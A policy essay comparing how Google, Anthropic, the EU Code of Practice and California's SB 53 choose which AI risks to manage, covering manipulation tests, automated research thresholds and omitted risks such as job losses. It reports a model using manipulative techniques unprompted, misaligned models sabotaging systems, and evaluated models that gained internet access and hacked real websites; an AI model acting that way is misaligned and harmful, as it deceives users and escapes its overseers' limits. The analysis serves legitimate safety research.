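Google introduced the manipulation threshold in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through conversations with people. The change must also be reasonably likely to add to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Google doesn't specify in the framework how large a change must be to count as substantial.

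In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the threshold as a way to put the company's research on manipulation into practice. EU rules may have been another reason, since the EU's code of practice also singles out harmful manipulation. In version 3.0, the company promised to review whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the EU's term. Version 3.1 replaced that term with "significant and severe risk".

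Google recommends the same level of security for models that reach the manipulation threshold as for those that reach the CBRN and cyber thresholds. Version 3.1 raised this level to Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals who might steal a model. Google decided against costlier measures for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's criteria can exclude a slow harm from its framework, whereas Google includes manipulation and uses its slowness only as a reason to limit spending on security.

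### How Google tests for manipulation

The tests are based on a distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. A chatbot persuades someone rationally if it changes their mind with relevant facts and sound reasons. It manipulates them if it deliberately bypasses their ability to reason, for example by frightening them into a bad decision about their health.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot. Google had told the chatbot to persuade them of a particular position and had given it a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

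Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, even without being told to persuade anyone. Google concluded that the model did not come near the alert threshold. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies.

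*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger project, with nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro involving 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, finance and health. In finance, participants made simulated investment decisions, and in health they chose between dietary supplements. Participants who talked to the model exchanged at least five messages with it.

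The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in two versions of the experiment. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they didn't mention these techniques and told it not to deceive people or make up information, which let them see how often it manipulated people without being told to. A third group of participants read information cards that favoured one side, so the researchers could compare the model with one-sided information.

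Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but that the results differed between topics and countries. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the effect was weakest for health. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A developer therefore can't judge the danger just by counting manipulative sentences in transcripts, though that would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

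The experiments measure manipulation only indirectly. Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy", because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to a good argument. They also couldn't ethically cause real harm, so they studied low-stakes versions of the decisions that worry them. King warns that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. A small donation is also much less serious than the severe harm described in the threshold, and the judgement that Gemini 3 Pro was far below that threshold depends on Google's experts as well as on the data.

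Google has kept testing for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has about fifteen pages on the subject, including tests by outsiders. The report's section on how well safeguards against misuse work has headings for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

### Misuse of one model or a change in society

The manipulation threshold concerns the misuse of one model, although the harm could spread through a whole society. Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model's abilities to cause harm. King adds that the threshold covers direct interactions between people and AI. If a government used a Gemini model to hold private conversations with millions of foreign voters and shifted their votes, the threshold could apply. The damage to democracy would count too, since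 Google includes "democratic degradation" among the possible harms when it models the risk.

The threshold fits poorly with propaganda that AI writes and people read on social media, because the readers never interact with the model. It also doesn't fit a gradual loss of trust to which many companies' models contribute, none of them especially manipulative. A companion chatbot that makes people dependent on it, with no malicious user involved, would fall outside Google's definition of misuse. The 2026 report discusses all three in its section on manipulation, so Google's "yes" for that hazard covers only part of it.

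Akbulut and colleagues come closer than the framework does to addressing harm to society. They point out that small harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, and give this as one reason to study small harms. They also treat manipulation as harmful in itself, because it interferes with a person's reasoning even if the person loses nothing by it. Google leaves this interference out of its threshold and considers only outcomes.

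### Structural risks behind the research thresholds

Structural risks appear in version 3.1 only as a possible result of automated AI research. Google sets two critical levels for such research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google says misuse, misalignment and structural risks could all become severe at these levels. In version 3.0, Google referred only to "other pathways to severe harm".

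In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google explains what these structural risks might be. If some companies or countries automated AI research far ahead of others, economic power could become concentrated and international relations less stable. AI might also advance faster than governments and other institutions could adapt. Concentrated economic power is similar to the market concentration risk that Bengio's team dropped from its list in 2026.

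Google admits that these scenarios are abstract and lack historical data, so it doesn't estimate how much a model would add to them and sets the thresholds by general judgement instead. The measurements are also quite simple. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used five research tasks that take human engineers several hours, and the model scored well below the alert threshold. In October 2026, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research overall, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

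A developer can therefore set a threshold for a structural risk it cannot measure, as long as it can identify an ability that would make the risk worse. But the safeguards Google describes mainly address theft, misuse and misaligned behaviour. Tighter security would stop a thief from copying a model that automates research, but it would not reduce the economic power the model gave Google.

### Do Google's reasons hold up?

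Research on social effects has clearly influenced the framework in one case. Google based its threat model for manipulation on a 2024 paper by its own researchers, El-Sayed and colleagues, about how generative AI persuades people. That paper also shaped the experiments. Akbulut and colleagues also cite Bengio and colleagues (2026), apparently the International AI Safety Report, as a sign of growing public interest in manipulation. But their research paper was published six months after the threshold, so the citation doesn't show that the report influenced Google's choice of risks. Google has not set thresholds for its concerns about companionship, inequality and shared moral views.

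Google's work on manipulation weakens the argument that structural risks should be set aside because each needs its own approach. Manipulation also needs its own approach, and Google still developed new experiments to study it, finding that results from one topic or country might not apply to another.

The argument that structural risks leave time to respond is hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2025 paper. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They also think automated research could speed up progress so much that people would have very little time to notice problems and react. Institutions would then also have less time to respond to structural risks, as Google warns in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

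One developer can't solve a structural risk alone, but Google also says that its security recommendations for the risks it does track will work only if the whole industry follows them. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may also consider whether other companies offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, dangerous models could become common even though each release seemed to make little difference. That would be a structural risk by the definition in the 2025 paper.

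Google's reasoning is more convincing for unemployment. Testing a single model can't show how many employers will use it to replace staff, and if Google withheld the model, those employers could buy a similar one from a competitor. Google could still study the effects and publish what it found, but it is unclear what safeguard a threshold would trigger.

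## Anthropic: a few threats chosen by expected damage

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 because competition between developers creates a problem that none of them can solve alone. In earlier versions, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. For each threshold, it therefore now lists the measures it plans to take by itself and those it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. Competition between developers is a structural risk that shaped the framework, though it is not on the framework's list of threats.

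Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months and assess its models together. Under the policy, Anthropic must explain in each report how it decided which threats to assess. It limits both documents to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It does not use California law's definition of the term.

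### How Anthropic chooses threats

The company sets out its criteria in an appendix to the first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. It gives priority to threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. One way to combine them is to calculate expected damage, by multiplying the probability of each harm a threat could cause by the size of that harm and adding up the results:

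$$E = p_1 d_1 + p_2 d_2 + \dots + p_n d_n$$

Here *E* is the expected damage from a threat, each *p* is the probability of one harm, and each *d* is the size of that harm. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Threat | Possible harms in one year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered epidemic | 0.1% chance of $10 trillion; 1% chance of $50 billion | $10 billion + $0.5 billion = $10.5 billion |
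| AI-assisted fraud | 90% chance of $5 billion; 10% chance of $20 billion | $4.5 billion + $2 billion = $6.5 billion |
| Job losses | 20% chance of $400 billion | $80 billion |

The epidemic ranks above fraud, although in most years it would do no damage. If the chance of the worst epidemic were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, its expected damage would fall to $1.5 billion and fraud would rank higher. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the ranking depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and at other times reasons informally.

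Job losses come top in the example, because a slow harm that affects millions of people can have a very large expected damage.

Anthropic applies the idea to sabotage by AI models. If sabotage made some global catastrophe 50% more likely, the catastrophe's expected damage would rise from *pd* to 1.5*pd*. The sabotage would account for the extra 0.5*pd*, which is half as much as the original danger. For this reason, Anthropic ranks sabotage close to its most serious threats, even though sabotage might do little harm directly.

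Anthropic also requires that AI clearly add to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create. This helps explain why it now concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, whereas its 2025 framework also covered radiological and nuclear ones. Like Meta, Anthropic thinks the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is access to materials. It still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

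Anthropic then gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons, and those attacks have caused limited casualties. Anthropic keeps these weapons on its list because natural epidemics show how much damage a pathogen can do. It cites an International Monetary Fund projection that COVID-19 would cost the world $28 trillion in output between 2020 and 2025. It also has preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack, though it calls the methods very uncertain.

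Finally, Anthropic considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and how hard it would be to notice a threat early and respond. If a threat gives little warning, preventing it makes more sense than waiting for signs of it. This probably counts against including job losses, which governments can track in employment statistics. Anthropic treats early warning as one factor to weigh, whereas OpenAI and Meta make the speed or permanence of a harm a condition for including it.

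In print, Anthropic applies the criteria only to the threats it chose, so a reader can't tell which criteria kept employment or cyberattacks off the list, or how close either came to being included. The appendix doesn't cite the International AI Safety Report or any other outside list of risks.

### The four threats

The February Risk Report covers the four threats for which the policy sets thresholds.

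| Threat | What Anthropic fears | Its risk rating in February 2026 | Closest match in the 2026 International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain and use them | Very low but not negligible | Malicious use |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Malicious use |
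| Sabotage by AI models | A model with wide access inside a company or government tampers with its systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible | Loss of control |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control | Very low | Loss of control, in part |

Anthropic gives three reasons to fear automated R&D. First, AI systems with dangerous goals could use the resulting technology against people. Second, automated AI research could bring on many other risks at once. Third, rapid progress could change who holds power within and between countries, even if people kept full control of their AI systems. Anthropic's example is an authoritarian government that takes a lead in AI and uses it to get ahead in science and technology, which gives it unexpected power to wage war and watch its citizens.

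That danger is partly structural. The government in the example intends to gain power, and some of what it does with that power would be misuse. But the balance between countries could shift even if every laboratory used AI lawfully and every system worked, because one country's research had become much faster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the missile submarines is similar. The risk chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report has no section on this harm.

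Anthropic says it is most concerned about major, lasting changes in the global balance of power, where the value at stake could be several times what is at stake in the other threats on its list. Its staff have not agreed on how likely such changes are, so the company cannot calculate the expected damage. They consider the changes at least plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance key fields.

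### What the R&D threshold measures

The policy's threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt the balance of power. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. In practice, Anthropic tests only for progress in AI research, because current systems are probably strongest in that field and the company finds it easier to assess.

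In version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers wondered whether this meant doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, Anthropic made clear that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold:

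- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automated research is largely responsible, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

The normal rate is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher. Doubling it is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and its methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and the scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

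Like Google's thresholds for automated research, Anthropic's threshold measures a possible cause of the structural harm rather than the balance of power itself. If AI research doubled in speed in every major country at once, Anthropic would meet its threshold even though no country had gained on another. A government with exclusive use of a somewhat weaker system might gain a great deal of power without the threshold being met. The closest thing to a measure of relative strength is an analysis comparing Anthropic's models with its competitors' models. Anthropic has to publish this analysis only if it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk.

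The recommended safeguards come a little closer to addressing the structural harm. Anthropic thinks any developer at this level should protect its models from theft by the most capable states and prevent its own employees from using them to cause a catastrophe. It explicitly includes the chief executive, who should not be able to get around the company's internal rules. Such controls could stop a few people inside a company from seizing power with its technology, but would not limit the power a company or government gained by using the technology as its owner intended. Anthropic recommends these controls to the whole industry and has not promised to adopt them on its own.

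METR reviewed the R&D section of the February report with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered at the time, was very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR thinks AI research is probably a good early indicator for other fields, but says Anthropic should have argued for this. It also objects that Anthropic considered only full automation, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction.

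Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, because the model had done too well on most of the automated tests for them to be informative. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question. METR based its conclusion largely on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but criticism this direct suggests that it didn't soften the findings much.

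### The August report and the November determination

Anthropic kept the same subjects in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to 15 July, but had changed two of the definitions since February. The threshold for novel weapons now depends on whether AI can replace the experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. This is a stricter test of how AI would help than February's, but the threshold now also covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, where the February version required far more damage.

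Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment, its new heading for sabotage, from very low to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, and that this made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released by then.

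On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the R&D threshold, in an amendment to its prospectus (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public). A day earlier, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the determination rests on future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done, and the policy allows the company to act on progress it expects.

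Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes unconventional research on security, risk reports that outsiders review, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats. It doesn't include an automatic halt. Anthropic separately commits to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model at this level and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead.

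On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had already stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it thought that appropriate, so it could pause, and declare the threshold met, without finding that AI had changed any country's power.

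### Where the other risks go

Anthropic leaves less extreme harms to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. Since December 2025, it has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law and other regulations. The table lists the eight hazards in the 2026 International AI Safety Report and shows where Anthropic describes related work in a July 2026 overview and in its Risk Report. Some of that work covers only part of a hazard.

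| Hazard | Threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy? | Where else Anthropic deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal content | No | Usage Policy and tests for misuse such as fraud |
| Manipulation | No | Frontier Compliance Framework; work on election integrity |
| Cyberattacks | No | Frontier Compliance Framework; monitoring of attackers who use AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, two | Frontier Compliance Framework |
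| Reliability | No | Research on models that tell users what they want to hear |
| Loss of control | Yes | Frontier Compliance Framework; alignment research |
| Labour market | No | Economic Index and other economic research |
| Human autonomy | No | Research on AI's emotional effects and on models that encourage delusions |

The Economic Index is the most developed of the projects on systemic risks. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 and had published six editions by July 2026. Its researchers analyse millions of anonymised conversations with Claude to see which work tasks people use AI for and how that changes over time, and they publish the data. The Index can show, for example, that people are handing more programming work to Claude, but not, by itself, whether an employer then hired fewer programmers. It also doesn't include conversations with other companies' chatbots.

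In separate research, Anthropic has tried to connect AI use with employment. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a measure called observed exposure. It combines what language models could do in an occupation with what people actually use them for, and gives more weight to work-related uses and to those that automate a task. The most exposed workers tended to be older, better educated and better paid, and were more often women. The researchers found only limited evidence that AI had affected employment by early 2026. Anthropic plans to repeat the analysis, hoping to detect disruption more reliably than if it started measuring afterwards.

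Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for job losses, so no result from the Index or the employment research would oblige the company to act under it. Even a sharp rise in unemployment among exposed workers would not require Anthropic to delay a model. The company uses the findings to advise governments instead. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which cites the Index, says that a policy response depends on being able to see labour-market disruption as it develops.

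Anthropic divides its requests to governments in the same way. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes two proposals. One would let governments block dangerous AI deployments. The other, which covers labour disruption, would prepare workers for AI and share its financial benefits.

### Whether a short list makes better safeguards

Anthropic argues that it can develop more robust safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It adds that some of this work will also help with other risks. Protection against theft, for example, keeps a model from fraudsters as well as terrorists. Anthropic also expects its work on sabotage to give it early experience with problems that will matter more when AI does most of its research.

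In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that it is useful to focus on specific threats but worries that a company will neglect the ones it didn't choose. He finds it odd to leave out cyberattacks. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. Events since the spring partly support him. Hacking incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment, so a risk without its own threshold affected one that has a threshold.

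Anthropic describes eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, and argues that its safeguards deal with each. Mowshowitz's more general objection is that if the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, their success against the eight is little evidence that they would work against a ninth. It would be better evidence if the company had designed them without knowing the eight. The same objection applies to a list of four threats. Anthropic promises that its safeguards will partly generalise, but this is hard to check without testing them against something that was not on the list.

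Being on the list doesn't guarantee good protection either. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered a large body of work by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious matter in the report. Mowshowitz mentions another lapse, in which models in an evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. A defender of the short list could answer that Anthropic would miss more such lapses if it had to cover twenty threats instead of four.

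That answer is reasonable for risks that need the same staff and kinds of defence. It is weaker for job losses, because the economists Anthropic already employs to study them are not the people who build filters for biological weapons. A threshold for employment would take little attention from the other threats, though Anthropic, like Google, would still have to decide what safeguard the threshold should trigger.

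## EU and California law: which risks developers must consider

Anthropic chose its four threats by its own criteria, but EU law now limits that choice for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there. The AI Act requires these companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which under the Act include those from weapons and cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

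The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the European Commission published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet its duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

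### A wide list and four fixed risks

The Code has two layers of risks. The wide layer covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. An appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, gives examples that signatories must draw on. The examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, threats to economic security, and "risks from concentration of power".

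This layer includes several subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped in 2026, such as bias, privacy and the environment. It also includes concentration of power, which overlaps with the report's old section on market concentration. Unemployment is not a named example, but it fits under economic security. Copyright has a separate chapter in the Code.

The narrow layer consists of four "specified" risks:

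- **CBRN:** a model makes an attack or accident with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

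A signatory must treat these four as systemic risks whatever its own analysis shows. It must also decide whether any risks on the wide list qualify.

### How a fifth risk would qualify

A risk on the wide list has to pass through several steps before a signatory must manage it.

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that its model could pose. It uses sources such as literature reviews, expert interviews, records of past incidents and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
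2. It examines the nature and causes of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, because they come from the Act's definition. The risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.
3. It identifies the risks that qualify and writes scenarios for how each could happen.
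4. It gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
5. It sets criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin.
6. It goes ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can do most of the work of an insurance office. Any competent literature review would find studies of AI and employment, so job losses should get onto the list in the first step. They would probably pass two of the three tests in the second step, because mass redundancies would have a significant impact on the EU market and the model could reach thousands of employers through other companies' software.

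The remaining test, whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, is harder to apply. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk is not specific to them if insurers could replace the same staff with last year's cheaper models, but it may be if only the newest model can handle the whole job. The answer could therefore change with each release, and the company making the judgement has an interest in the result.

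Under the Code, six further characteristics can count towards including a risk, such as how fast it could develop, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. The Code treats speed and permanence only as factors to weigh, so a slow harm like unemployment can still qualify.

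A fifth risk also wouldn't need a capability threshold. For the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Our imaginary company could, for instance, judge job losses by how quickly its customers were cutting staff. One common objection to tracking effects on society, that no test of a model can measure them, therefore doesn't apply.

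But a company that identifies a fifth risk takes on more obligations. If it called job losses a systemic risk, it would have to justify to the AI Office why the losses from its model were acceptable, and hold the model back if it couldn't. It avoids both obligations if it decides in the second step that job losses don't qualify.

### Whether the Code relies on the report

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in December 2024, drew on the International AI Safety Report to choose risks. One consideration, "Coverage", was whether major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognised a risk. The draft's four examples of such guidance are the report's interim edition and documents from the G7's Hiroshima Process, a UN advisory body and the OECD.

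This is better evidence of influence than a similarity between two lists, but the influence was probably modest. The report was one of four references, and developers' frameworks already covered weapons and hacking. Appearing in the report was also not enough for a risk to be selected, since the interim report had a section on labour markets and the drafters left that risk out. Two of their other considerations probably counted against it: whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk itself, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it.

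The final version of the Code omits the reference to the report. Its drafters say only that they chose the four specified risks "taking into account international approaches", and the report is not named in the commitments, the glossary or the appendix on risks. A signatory may still read the report for its literature review, but those parts of the Code contain no instruction to do so.

Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the safety chapter while also chairing the report. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the text, the chairs and vice-chairs of those groups urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Seven months later, Bengio's team narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier. The two decisions follow the same reasoning, but that doesn't show that either caused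 the other.

### How discrimination lost its place

The second draft had five selected risks. The fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination, which could happen if many employers or banks made decisions with the same biased model. In the third draft (March 2025), the drafters moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks included neither harmful bias nor loss of privacy, although the Act itself gives both as examples of risk. More than a dozen organisations and researchers then argued in a joint letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the change would turn an investigation of risks into an optional selection by the companies.

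The letter's signatories accused the drafters of diverging from an international consensus. As evidence, they quoted the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which describes scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations as "already well established" harms. That argument would be harder to make with the 2026 edition, which has no sections on bias or privacy.

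According to the letter, one of the drafters' three reasons for the change was that companies would find it easiest to comply if the Code followed the kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. (The exception was probably Cohere's, which names both discrimination and child exploitation.) If the drafters did reason this way, the law partly copied the developers' choice of risks, which would help explain why the law and the developers' frameworks match.

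Another reason was that discrimination arises more clearly in a finished product than in the underlying model. That is partly true, since a bank's decisions depend on how it uses a model. But a bias the model picks up in training can pass into every product built on it, and the bank may not be able to remove it. The drafters had made this point themselves in the second draft.

The third reason was that a systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities. The letter's signatories thought this reading too narrow because the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact. The final Code keeps the capability test. Unlike the third draft, it requires developers who sign it to draw on the wide list, but it does not restore discrimination to the specified risks.

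### How the wide list falls away in METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) shows what a developer might write to follow the Code. METR published it for any company to copy and adapt, and warned that it did not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

The template's imaginary developer first reviews risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. Examples include economic security and concentration of power. The developer then always selects the four specified risks for analysis and may add others based on their scale, speed, reversibility and connection with advanced capabilities.

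METR supplies sample tiers for three of the four risks. A model reaches the cybersecurity tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the model against theft and verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its most advanced hacking abilities. For manipulation, the fourth risk, METR instead notes that the developer should define a measurable tier.

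METR's template gives no sample tier or safeguard for economic security. It mentions concentration of power again only in a footnote, where METR suggests that letting outsiders use a model to automate AI research might help prevent it. METR reminds developers to set tiers for every risk they select, "not just the four key risks", but a company that filled in the template without adding anything would review the wide list in one paragraph and manage only those four risks.

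METR removed the examples in the template's 18 November 2025 version, which also covers California's law and marks which passages come from which law. The developer now reviews "risks of significant harm" to the same five interests, and the text no longer mentions economic security or concentration of power. The cut is understandable because compliance did not require the examples, but a company that starts from the newer version has no prompt to think about either subject.

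### No fifth risk at the three leading developers

The frameworks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use for these rules all cover the four specified risks. None of the three has published acceptance criteria for a fifth systemic risk, though other signatories may have.

A company could also have considered a fifth risk in private. For each model, signatories must send the AI Office a report that describes how they handled the wide list. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know why a company rejected economic security as a risk even if the public does not.

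Even for the specified risks, published frameworks don't always include everything the Code requires. The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI has published none, though the full framework it sends to the AI Office may contain some. Other companies also seem to find manipulation difficult. CADE's *GPAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed the subject at its third meeting.

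The Code probably helped bring manipulation back into OpenAI's safety framework. But it has had no visible effect on how these companies treat employment or concentration of power, even though both fall within the risks they must consider.

### What California's definition excludes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, rather than for a wide list of risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

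The law also covers such an incident only if the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

The table compares both sets of rules with the eight hazards in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

| Hazard in the 2026 report | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
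|---|---|---|
| Criminal content | Wide list | Mostly excluded |
| Manipulation | Specified, if it targets large populations or high-stakes decisions | Excluded, unless it is part of an incident that counts for another reason |
| Cyberattacks | Specified, if large-scale and sophisticated | Included if the model acts without meaningful oversight and the harm is large enough |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specified | Included if the harm is large enough |
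| Reliability | Wide list, for example as major accidents | Mostly excluded |
| Loss of control | Specified | Included if the harm is large enough |
| Labour market | Wide list, under economic security | Excluded |
| Human autonomy | Wide list in part, under public mental health | Excluded |

The words "single incident" exclude large harms that add up over many separate events. If criminals used AI to take $5,000 from each of 400,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, twice the law's threshold. But if the thefts were separate crimes by unconnected gangs, none of them would come near it. Similarly, if conversations with a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 households over a year, no single incident would have killed more than one person.

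Job losses meet no part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They build up through many employers' decisions rather than a single incident, lost wages are not property damage, and office work done by a model is not criminal conduct. A developer's framework could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without mentioning either of the report's systemic hazards.

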